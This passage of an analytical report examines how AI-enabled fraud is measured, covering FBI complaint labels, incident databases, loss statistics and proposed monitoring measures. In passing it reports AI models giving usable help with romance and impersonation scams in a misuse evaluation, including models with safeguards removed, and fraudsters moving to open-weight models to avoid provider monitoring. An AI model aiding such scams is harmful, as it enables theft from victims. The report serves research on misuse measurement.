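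The number of frauds labelled as AI-related can also fall while AI use grows. In a hypothetical example, criminals use cloned voices in 100 frauds and AI-written emails in another 100. Half of the voice victims notice the AI and none of the email victims do, so the police record 50 AI-related frauds. The next year, the criminals use cloned voices in only 50 frauds and AI-written emails in 600. AI-enabled frauds have more than tripled, but if victims notice AI at the same rates, the police record only 25 as AI-related.

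Publicity can instead inflate the count, as it may have done in the City of London Police's figures. If every bank warned its customers about deepfakes, more victims would mention them, including some who were fooled by a human impersonator.

The FBI reports $632 million in AI-related investment losses and more than $8 billion in investment losses overall. It takes the difference as a sign that many victims don't realise AI is involved, but the difference would be just as large if victims noticed every use of AI and most investment fraudsters didn't use it.

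### The $224,000 average

The average loss in AI-related BEC complaints was 1.8 times the average for all BEC. The difference comes to about $14 million over the 135 AI-related complaints. One theft a little over half the size of Arup's would account for it, even if AI did not generally help criminals find richer targets or ask for more.

The gap could also arise because some victims are more likely than others to discover that criminals used AI. A company that loses a large sum has more reason to hire investigators, who may find evidence of AI. Suppose that 8,000 firms lose $50,000 each and 2,000 lose $400,000 each, for an average of $120,000. Criminals used AI in half of the thefts in each group. Among the victims of AI fraud, 1% of those with the smaller loss and 4% of those with the larger loss find out that AI was used. That gives 40 labelled complaints from each group, and the average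 loss across all 80 is $225,000. In this example AI had no effect on the size of the thefts, and the label appears on 0.8% of complaints although criminals used AI in 50% of frauds.

The other crime types don't show a consistent pattern either. The labelled cases cost less than average in romance and tech-support fraud but more than 11 times the average in phishing, where most complaints involve little or no loss.

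### Multiplying the label

The Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups, estimated losses from AI-enabled fraud in 2025 at $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). That figure is almost certainly the FBI's $893 million multiplied by about 7.1, rather than a separate measurement. The federation's estimates for all online crime ($148.2 billion) and for cryptocurrency ($80.7 billion) are also 7.1 times the FBI's corresponding figures.

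The multiplier corrects for victims who don't report, on the assumption that they are equally common in every kind of fraud. It doesn't correct for victims who report but don't notice the AI. beSpacific also describes the $6.3 billion as "another" sum, although the FBI's total already includes its AI-related complaints.

The multiplier itself is uncertain. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) estimates that 15 million Americans fell victim to scams in 2025 and lost $68 billion, about 3.3 times the FBI's total. With that multiplier, AI-enabled fraud would come to $2.9 billion instead of $6.3 billion. Like other loss surveys, Gallup's depends heavily on a minority of large losses, since the average loss was $5,578 but 56% of scams cost $500 or less.

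### Counting news stories

AI incident databases collect reports of many kinds of harm from AI, including fraud. The best known, the AI Incident Database, is a crowd-sourced collection of media reports (Booth, TIME, 2026). It recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, which draws on Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

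A fraud gets into the database if a victim or the police talk about it, a journalist writes a story that mentions AI, and an editor adds the story. Few frauds get that far. The 362 incidents cover every kind of AI harm worldwide, while the FBI alone received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI. A deepfake of a finance director is usually more newsworthy than a false invoice that a firm paid after reading a polite email, and the firm may prefer to keep the payment quiet.

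The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* sorts the database's incidents by type of harm. In one version, it classed 329 of the 426 malicious-use incidents as fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. Across all the incidents, the most common purpose of the AI system was to make deepfake videos. That probably reflects what journalists can recognise and illustrate more than what criminals use most.

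Counts by date also reflect when editors had time to add entries, as well as when the harm happened. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports that editors added 108 entries between November 2025 and January 2026. They added 148 between May and July 2026, but some of these came from working through older reports, which can produce clusters, such as a batch from Kosovo (Atherton, 2026). Totals for past years also change, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns, so the count for a recent year will tend to be lower at first than it is later.

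The OECD's monitor automatically gathers AI incidents from news articles. By November 2026 it had listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards, including a report from Serbia of AI-generated influencers in shopping scams. Help Net Security reports that the monitor's monthly count reached 435 at the start of 2026 and had averaged more than 300 in recent months. At that rate it would record at least 3,600 a year, ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. Both rely on the press, so the gap comes largely from different rules about what to count, and neither total can be used to estimate how much harm AI does.

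The OECD adds that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Using a share adjusts for the growth in coverage, but more stories about new products would lower the share even if fraud stayed the same.

### What AI companies can see

Chatbot providers have evidence that victims and journalists lack, because they can see people asking a model for help with a scam. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish reports on misuse they have found and accounts they have closed. These reports are good evidence of what criminals do with AI. They can show, for instance, that a gang uses a model to translate messages and draft replies but still has a person send them.

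The reports are much weaker evidence of how often it happens. A provider that doubles its team of investigators may close twice as many accounts without any change in misuse. One account can also serve many criminals. In August 2025 Anthropic described a chat bot for romance scammers that had more than 10,000 users a month and relied partly on Anthropic's models. Closing the account behind such a service would count as one ban.

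Many criminal requests also look harmless. The scam workers Gressel and colleagues interviewed mostly wanted help with friendly messages, and someone courting a person abroad might ask for the same help. Investigators can sometimes recognise a gang by its pattern of use, such as one account writing to dozens of romantic partners, but a worker who spread the requests over several accounts would be much harder to spot.

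AI providers rarely learn what happened after the model answered. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to run them. That is encouraging, but the estimate compares numbers of uses rather than money lost or saved. One successful use by a scammer could cost a victim $100,000, while one successful check might save nothing, because many people check messages they were never going to answer.

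Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, leave no record with a provider, and small ones were good enough to write Czybik and colleagues' tailored emails. If providers get better at catching fraudsters, careful fraudsters have more reason to switch to open-weight models. Providers would then report less misuse, or only misuse by careless criminals, while total misuse stayed the same or grew.

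### Laws that require reports

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Fraud can qualify in principle, because the law's definition of a catastrophic risk includes theft by false pretences. But it counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight and a single incident causes more than $1 billion in damage or kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The losses in all the AI-related complaints that the FBI received in 2025 total less than $1 billion, and the Arup theft would have had to be 40 times as large to reach that threshold.

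The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, including serious harm to property. The Act doesn't set a minimum sum, so a theft like Arup's might count. But the provider would first have to learn of the theft and connect it to its own model, and a victim who can't tell that AI wrote an email can't identify the model.

Reporting rules for victims and banks have more suitable thresholds, though they weren't designed to measure AI. Listed American companies must disclose cybersecurity incidents that are material to investors, which an average BEC theft rarely is. American banks must report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more to the Treasury, which would cover most BEC thefts, since the median was $35,000 in 2017. In November 2024 the Treasury's financial-crime unit, FinCEN, asked banks to add a key term to these reports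 when they suspect deepfakes. However, banks see the payment but seldom the message that prompted it, so use of the term, like the FBI's label, depends largely on what the customer noticed.

### The case that AI explains little

Sceptics can point out that fraud was growing quickly before criminals had language models. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, or 57% a year. In the three years after ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, losses grew by 27% a year, to $20.9 billion. The average annual increase in dollars was only slightly larger than before, at about $3.5 billion compared with $3.1 billion. The totals don't show a jump when AI arrived, although the pandemic may have inflated the earlier growth, and losses might have levelled off without AI.

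The growth in 2025 also has other visible causes. Total losses rose by about $4.3 billion, and losses in complaints involving cryptocurrency rose by $2 billion, nearly half of that. Even if AI-related losses had been zero in 2024, the $893 million in 2025 would account for only 21% of the increase. Losses through machines that convert cash into cryptocurrency rose by 58% to $389 million, and people over 60 lost two thirds of it. These machines help criminals collect money whether or not AI wrote the message.

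Fraudsters can also use cheap labour instead of AI. The FBI attributes cryptocurrency investment fraud, the largest source of losses in its data at $7.2 billion, mainly to forced-labour compounds in Southeast Asia, whose workers can hold long, personal conversations with many victims without AI. Hughes and colleagues' study of underground forums also supports the sceptics, because it found that AI mostly reinforced existing ways of working.

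The weak point in this case is treating AI and forced labour as alternatives. If Gressel's interviewees are typical, workers in those compounds use AI every day. Cryptocurrency investment fraud accounts for about 35% of losses reported to the FBI, so criminals may have used AI at some stage in frauds responsible for at least a third of those losses, even though the label covers 4.3%.

### Used by criminals, or caused by AI?

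Using AI in a fraud isn't the same as causing the loss, because the gang might have stolen the money anyway. Suppose that frauds in which criminals use AI make up a share w of all losses, and that AI multiplies what those frauds bring in by k. Without AI they would have brought in w/k, so the share of losses that AI causes is

w − w/k = w(1 − 1/k)

| Share of losses from frauds that use AI (w) | AI raises takings by 10% (k = 1.1) | AI raises takings by 80% (k = 1.8) |
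|---|---|---|
| 4.3%, the FBI's label | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| 35%, the share of cryptocurrency investment fraud | 3.2% | 16% |

The 1.8 is the increase in clicks in the Braunschweig experiment, and nobody knows whether it applies to long investment scams. If the supply of money mules limits a gang, k could be close to 1 however good the messages are. The formula also ignores criminals who could not have committed fraud without AI, whose victims' losses would all count toward AI's share, and gangs that gain victims only by taking them from other gangs. Estimates of AI's share based on the same figures from the FBI's report can therefore differ by a factor of 40.

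Estimating k requires a comparison with what would have happened without AI. Records from a raided scam centre might allow this if managers gave some teams an AI tool months before others. Investigators could then compare how takings per worker changed in each group. Comparing only the takings after the tool arrived would be misleading, because managers may give new tools to their best workers.

Fraud can also be compared across languages. AI should help most where few foreign criminals write the language well, so message fraud should have grown faster in Finnish, for example, than in English after models became fluent in both. Proofpoint's finding that phishing detections grew three times as fast in Europe as worldwide would fit this pattern, but a few large campaigns or a change in Proofpoint's customers could produce the same result. Card theft in the same countries would be a useful control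 because it depends much less on good writing.

When a provider blocks a gang or a whole country, researchers can also compare the number of fraudulent messages before and after the block. A sudden fall in a blocked gang's messages would show that it needed the model. If the number didn't fall, that would show little, because the gang could have moved to another model within hours.

The share w is easier to estimate than k because many victims still have the messages that deceived them. Investigators could take a random sample of fraud complaints, including those that don't mention AI, and ask AI providers to search their logs for the same text. A match would be strong evidence that the criminal used that provider's model. The privacy problems are serious. The result would also be a minimum, because providers don't keep every conversation, and messages written with open-weight models or edited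 by hand would not match.

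## What should monitoring of AI-enabled fraud track?

Victims rarely know whether a criminal used AI, so counts of AI-related fraud will stay unreliable. Monitoring would do better to track all fraud for the changes that should follow as AI makes scams easier to tailor to each target, such as more convincing messages and a wider range of victims.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on AI risks, there is limited systematic data on how often criminals use AI-generated content and how much harm it does. Most of the evidence comes from incident databases. The seven measures below would fill part of this gap, and most of them match a term in the loss equation, L = N(1 − d)sv.

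| Measure | Calculation | Who holds the data | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of losses | Median, 99th percentile and share of money in the largest 1% of losses | Police, banks | v |
| Repeated tests | Share of a fixed group who fall for simulated attacks | Employers, researchers | The victim's part of s |
| Attacker's cost per theft | Cost per delivered message divided by success rate | Researchers, police | The smallest v worth stealing |
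| Recipients of tailored attacks | Share of tailored messages sent to people or firms with little to steal | Mail providers | N for tailored attacks |
| Weighted detection | Share of the money at risk, and of campaigns, that defences stop | Banks, mail providers | d |
| Attempted and completed theft | Money criminals tried to move and money they got | Banks, police | The bank's part of s |
| Victim surveys | Share of people and firms targeted, robbed and willing to report | Statistical agencies | The reporting share, r |

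### The spread of losses

Fraud losses are heavy-tailed, so monitoring should report the median, the 99th percentile and the share of losses from the largest 1% of cases alongside the total. If tailoring helps criminals defraud a larger number of ordinary firms, the median should move towards what such firms can lose. If it helps them reach the richest targets, the 99th percentile and the top 1% share should rise while the median barely changes.

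The 99th percentile of losses is reliable only with many cases. If losses roughly follow a Pareto distribution with tail exponent α, its typical error is about 1/(α√k), where k is the number of losses above it. The FBI received 24,768 complaints about business email compromise (BEC) in 2025, so k is about 248 and the typical error is about 5% at α = 1.2. Singapore had 262 BEC cases in the first half of 2026, which leaves two or three losses above the 99th percentile and a typical error of around 50%. A country with that few cases could publish the 90th percentile instead, with an error of about 16%.

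Agencies should publish these figures separately for each type of fraud. In the UK, total losses rose by only 4% in 2025, but Payment Expert (2026) reports opposite trends in the two main types. Losses from unauthorised fraud, in which a criminal uses someone's card or account without permission, fell by 5% to £703.4 million. Losses from authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a criminal persuades the victim to make the transfer, rose by 19% to £576.4 million. Better messages should matter most in APP fraud.

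The unit of counting also affects the size of recorded losses. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) counts each defrauded card or account as a case, so someone who loses money from two cards appears as two smaller losses.

### Repeating the same test

Each of the click experiments with AI-written emails ran once, so none can show whether the attacks are improving. A monitor could test the same group of people every six months, randomly sending each person a generic email, one tailored by an old AI model, or one from the best current model. A rise in clicks on only the newest emails would mean the attacks had improved, while a fall on all three would mean people had become more careful.

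With about 700 people in each of the three groups, the test would detect a rise in the click rate from 10% to 15% four times out of five. It would need about 3,800 per group to detect a rise to 12% equally often. People who take part repeatedly will become unusually good at spotting phishing, so the researchers should replace some of them each round and compare the newcomers with the veterans.

Not every click on a phishing link leads to theft. Police who seize a phishing server may find records of how many people opened the page and how many entered a password. If banks then checked how many of those accounts lost money, researchers could measure the share of clicks that lead to theft instead of borrowing a figure from online marketing.

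Phone scams need a separate test. Heiding, Verdun and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, gave 4,100 American adults a recording or transcript of a scam call. Overall, 16.5% said they would or might comply, rising to 36% for a call supposedly from a relative in distress. These figures probably overstate how many people would pay, because they are survey answers and include people who were unsure, but repeating the survey could still show a trend. The study split participants among 37 versions, or about 110 people each, so the result for any one version could easily be off by seven percentage points, and a monitor should test fewer versions.

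The UK's AI Security Institute has built a test of how AI models respond to requests for help with fraud. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models for help with romance scams, impersonating a chief executive and identity theft. They graded 20,088 answers using another model, which they had checked against human experts. Of these answers, 88.5% were refusals or generic information, and 5.6% contained something a criminal could use immediately. For the two models with their safeguards removed, the share of immediately usable answers was 22.5%.

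Mai and colleagues designed the test to track risk over time, but its average score could be misleading. It would fall if AI companies tightened their safeguards, even if the modified models that a determined criminal can download were getting better, so those models need a separate trend line. The test also covers only text, and the newest models it includes date from 2025, so it is due for a repeat. Most importantly, it measures how much help a model gives, not whether a victim would believe the result.

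General tests of persuasion do not settle that question either. The AI Security Institute found that AI was most persuasive in long, detailed conversations, but said it was unclear whether people would choose to have these outside an experiment. Victims of romance scams do have long conversations, so this doubt applies less to them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes mixed evidence on personalisation, with gains of about three percentage points in some studies and little or none in others. Those studies mostly measure changes of opinion, and people may change their minds about a policy far more readily than they would send money to a stranger.

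### The attacker's cost per theft

The cost per theft is the break-even value, c / s. At the cost and click rate of the AI-tailored emails in Braunschweig, each theft would cost about $12 if 2.35% of clicks led to a theft, matching the conversion rate in online marketing. Tailoring emails by hand at American wages would cost about $710 per theft.

The borrowed 2.35% rate is the weakest part of the $12 estimate, which could be anywhere from about $4 to $48 using rates from different industries. But if the rate stays the same, it cancels out when researchers compare one year's cost with the next, so the estimated trend is more reliable than the estimated cost in any single year.

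The price of using a model is a poor substitute for this measure. Generating an email costs 0.2 to 0.4 cents according to *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), while the whole process cost three to five cents in the experiments that sent emails. If generating the text were free, an attacker would save only about a tenth of the cost. Researchers should price the whole attack, including finding facts about the target, registering domains and answering replies.

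Cost matters most for attacks that are close to breaking even. In the voice study, human callers lost about $27 an hour at American wages, while calls using the best AI voices made a profit of $1 to $3 an hour. With margins that thin, a modest fall in costs could make automated calls attractive to many more criminals.

A lower cost per theft may not lead to more theft, because the criminal still has to collect the money. If a money mule keeps several hundred dollars from each theft, cutting the cost of messages from $12 to $4 hardly matters. Police could ask arrested mules what they earned and publish the typical cut. Counts of mules are harder to interpret. UK Finance's members disrupted 12,438 mules in 2025, and a rise in that number could mean criminals had recruited more or banks had got better at finding them.

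### Who receives tailored attacks

If tailoring gets cheaper, tailored attacks should spread to people who were once not worth the effort. In the invented population of a million, the gang's total attempts rose by only about 10% when the cost fell, but 99% of its tailored messages then went to such people. The share of tailored attacks aimed at poorer targets is therefore a much more sensitive sign of cheaper tailoring than the total number of attacks.

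A mail provider could estimate this share from a random sample of the emails that its filter blocked or its customers reported. Staff or software would check whether each email contained correct facts about the recipient, then group the recipients by job and size of employer. Providers don't know how much money recipients have, but banks could publish the median account balance that customers had before criminals persuaded them to pay.

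The measure would be misleading if the provider signed up thousands of small firms, since more of its tailored emails would go to them. Calculating it for a fixed set of customers avoids that problem. The check must also exclude details that an ordinary script can copy from a mailing list, such as a name or an employer.

Researchers could also set up decoy accounts for invented people, some who seem rich and others who seem poor, and publish a made-up fact about each, such as a project at work. A message that mentions the project must come from a person or program that looked up the decoy. If such messages began to reach the poorer decoys, tailoring would have become cheap enough to use on them. But invented people have no real suppliers, friends or purchases, so decoys would miss attacks like the fake timber supplier. They could therefore show that tailored attacks had begun to spread to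 poorer targets, but not how far.

British loss figures don't yet suggest that fraud against companies has become easier. UK Finance reports that losses from invoice, fake chief executive and impersonation scams fell in 2025 to their lowest since the series began in 2020, which it credits to banks' investment in prevention and greater public awareness. Losses from purchase, investment and romance scams reached record highs. Loss figures can't show whether more small firms received tailored fake invoices and ignored them, so attempts need to be measured separately.

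### Detection by money and by campaign

A filter can stop more than 99% of messages while clicks rise tenfold, as in the earlier example of the company with 4,000 tailored emails. If each mass email put $100 at risk and each tailored one $3,000, the filter stopped 99.1% of the messages but only 82% of the money at risk. If the mass emails came from ten campaigns, all of which the filter stopped, and the tailored ones came from 40, of which it stopped two, then it stopped 12 of the 50 campaigns, or 24%.

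Banks already measure detection by value. UK Finance reports that they prevented £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2025, or 70p of every pound that criminals tried to steal, up from 67p the year before (TechRound, 2025). These figures leave out authorised push payment (APP) fraud, which depends on persuasion. Dividing the £1.68 billion by the sum of that amount and all fraud losses gives 57%, but this isn't a better measure, because it includes losses from APP fraud without including the APP fraud that banks prevented.

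Banks also have to estimate what a blocked criminal would have taken. If someone tries five times to spend £200 on a stolen card, one bank might record £1,000 of prevented fraud and another £200. Counting campaigns is similarly difficult, since a gang that keeps changing its subject line can look like many gangs.

Open Banking, the body behind the UK system that lets apps make payments from bank accounts, reports the share of payments that are fraudulent. In 2025 this was about one in 6,000 for its system, against one in 2,500 across the industry. The measure adjusts for growth in payments but doesn't account for the size of each fraud. If the system's frauds were more than 2.4 times as large as the industry's, relative to the average payment, it would be losing a larger share of the money it handles to criminals than the industry does.

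### Attempted and completed theft

The FBI scheme that asks banks to freeze stolen money already records both figures. In 2025 it handled 3,900 cases in which criminals tried to steal $1.16 billion. Banks froze $679 million, so the criminals got away with $485 million. The table compares the 2025 figures with the FBI's figures for 2023 and 2024.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 3,008 | 3,020 | 3,900 |
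| Attempted theft | $758 million | $848 million | $1,164 million |
| Frozen | $538 million | $562 million | $679 million |
| Share frozen | 71% | 66% | 58% |
| Not frozen | $220 million | $287 million | $485 million |

Completed theft more than doubled in two years, but attempted theft rose by only 54%. The rest of the increase came from banks freezing a smaller share of the money. An analyst who saw only completed theft would have attributed the whole increase to criminals trying to steal more.

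Even the rise in attempted theft came partly from a change in the scheme's rules, which brought in more international transfers from April 2024. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* reports 3,574 cases within the United States in 2025, with $833 million in attempted theft, of which $507 million was frozen. If the 2023 cases were all domestic, domestic attempted theft rose by 10% from 2023 to 2025, and the average attempt fell from about $252,000 to $233,000. The 326 international cases averaged just over $1 million, which is why the overall average rose.

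On the same comparison, the share frozen fell from 71% to 61%. The FBI doesn't say why. One hijacked bank account can involve 50 or more transfers to different accounts at once. Such cases became more common in 2025 and are presumably harder to stop. Victims may also have reported more slowly.

The scheme gives a limited view of fraud. It accepts only cases that meet its criteria, and it can do little about money that victims sent in cryptocurrency. Frozen money may also take a long time to reach its owner.

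Banks could publish figures on attempted theft for a much wider range of cases. In UK Finance's report, BioCatch, which sells software that looks for unusual behaviour by bank customers, says scam attempts at nine British financial institutions rose by 62% in 2025. Total British fraud losses rose by 4%. The institutions are not a random sample and BioCatch has a commercial interest in the result, but the gap is large enough to matter. If attempts are growing that fast, a small lapse by the banks would lead to much larger losses.

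### Asking people who didn't report

Only a survey can estimate the share of victims who report. The official estimate for the year to September 2024 was that one in seven frauds were reported. *Fraud Incidents in England and Wales Surge 31% to 4.2 Million*, a local news report on the ONS survey, gives one in eight for the year to March 2025. A fall in the reporting rate from one in seven to one in eight would cut complaints by an eighth with no change in fraud.

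Surveys would be good at measuring exposure, though they are poor at measuring large losses. If 5% of 30,000 adults surveyed had received a message from a stranger that used correct details about their work or family, that would be 1,500 respondents, and a rise to 6% would be easy to detect. Some respondents would forget or misremember these messages, and those who had lost money would probably remember best.

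Regulators can run surveys too. The UK Payment Systems Regulator's (PSR's) *APP Fraud Survey 2025* (2025) asked people how often they experienced fraud, whether they reported it and whether they got their money back. Such a survey could help explain why the PSR saw a drop in the types of fraud that its refund rules cover while UK Finance recorded a 19% rise in all APP losses. Fraud may have moved to payments outside the rules, and a survey of all victims would show whether it had.

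Surveys and complaints both miss people who are still being deceived. Of the 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud whom the FBI warned in 2025, 78% didn't know they were being defrauded. If a survey had reached them first, they would probably have described themselves as investors. Interviewing the same people again a year later would catch some of these cases.

### The case for counting attacks

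There is a good case for keeping counts, because they are cheap and quick to collect and reveal new campaigns before the money is gone. Loss statistics would not have shown the wave of toll texts in 2024, because nearly everyone who complained had lost nothing. Early complaints can also stop later thefts, as when a report about one fraudulent account helped a bank recall the $6 million from Oregon. British police say that victims' information helps them identify emerging threats, according to Sims, writing in a security trade magazine.

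All of this supports using complaint counts as an alarm, but not to judge whether fraud is getting worse. A sudden cluster of complaints about the same account or website is useful even if many victims don't report, because investigators only need enough reports to notice it. These clusters are harder to find when criminals write a different message for each victim. A yearly trend is useful only if the share of attacks that people report stays the same.

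Case counts from different annual reports are also hard to compare, because earlier figures can be revised. UK Finance's 2025 report gave 3.31 million cases for 2024. Its 2026 report gives 4.06 million for 2025 and puts the rise at 11%, which implies that the 2024 figure has since been raised to about 3.66 million. UK Finance warns that it revises its data when members send corrections. Comparing the two figures as first published would give a rise of 23%, about double the reported growth.

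Agencies should keep publishing fraud counts, with revised figures for earlier years and a note of any change in method, but leave the counts out of performance targets.

### Privacy, cost and incentives

Detailed loss data can identify people. When someone asked the ONS for individual records from its crime survey, including losses and refunds, it replied that the law prevented it from releasing them openly. Publishing percentiles instead avoids most of the problem, but in a small category even a percentile can identify a firm. If only two or three Singaporean companies are above the 99th percentile, competitors may be able to guess which ones. A simple rule would be to publish a percentile only when at least ten losses lie above it.

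Reading people's email to sample tailored attacks is more intrusive. Limiting the sample to messages that recipients have reported would be less intrusive, but people seem less willing to report tailored emails, so the sample would miss many of them.

The tests are cheap. At three cents an email, testing 2,100 people twice a year would cost $126 in computing. Most of the expense would be recruitment, ethical review and the time of staff who stop work to deal with the messages. A large victim survey costs far more, so adding a few questions on tailored messages to an existing survey is better value than starting a new one.

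Each measure would become less reliable if somebody's bonus or fine depended on it. A bank could improve its prevention figure by assuming that blocked criminals would have taken more, or by blocking many legitimate payments. Regulators should therefore also ask how many genuine payments the bank stopped. The FBI could raise its 58% freeze rate by refusing international cases, where banks froze only about 52% of the money. The PSR publishes fraud data partly to hold payment firms to account, which gives firms a reason to classify doubtful cases as outside the refund rules.

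Embarrassment and fear of further harm discourage institutions as well as individuals from reporting AI-driven fraud, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which recommends several routes for reporting. Fraud data may be easier to get from firms that receive something useful in return. UK Finance's members shared more than 929,000 intelligence records in 2025, and a system called Scams Signal passes live warnings from mobile networks to banks. When UK Finance and a large online platform tested using shared intelligence to screen adverts, the platform detected 30% more fraudulent ones.

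The measured benefits of sharing are still small. UK Finance attributes savings of £4.9 million to the shared records, about 0.4% of what criminals stole that year. But a trusted body could also use those records to calculate several of the measures above, without showing any firm's data to its rivals.

The largest gap in monitoring is outside the banks. UK Finance says that 66% of APP fraud begins online and another 17% through phone networks. It represents banks and wants technology companies to share the cost of refunds, so it has an interest in stressing where fraud begins. Even so, the first message usually passes through a platform or phone company, and the bank sees only the payment.

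### Reading the measures together

No single measure can distinguish a change in criminals' behaviour from a change in defences or reporting, but combining several measures narrows the possibilities. In the table, "counts" means attempts or complaints recorded by one source using the same method throughout.

| Pattern | What it suggests | What else could cause it | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
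| Counts down, median loss up | Criminals are sending fewer, better-targeted attacks | Defences stopped mostly small scams, as may have happened in Singapore in 2025 | Median within each type of fraud; clicks on the newest test emails |
| Counts up, median loss up | Criminals have added tailored attacks to their mass mail | A new way to collect large sums, such as couriers | Share of messages that are tailored; how victims paid |
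| Counts flat, victims more varied | Cheaper tailoring has made more people worth attacking | The source gained new kinds of customers | A fixed set of customers; decoy accounts |
| Counts up, median loss down | A mass campaign, or tailored attacks on people with little to steal | An agency made reporting easier | Number of campaigns; who receives tailored messages |
| Counts down, median loss down | Fraud has fallen | Victims with large losses stopped reporting | Victim survey |
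| Counts flat, attempted theft up, completed theft flat | Criminals are trying to take more and banks are stopping more | Banks changed how they estimate prevented theft | Share of money frozen, by type of transfer |
| Counts and losses flat, test clicks up, cost per theft down | Attacks have improved, but something else limits criminals, such as a shortage of mules | The tests don't resemble real attacks | Mules' typical cut; passwords and thefts recorded on seized servers |
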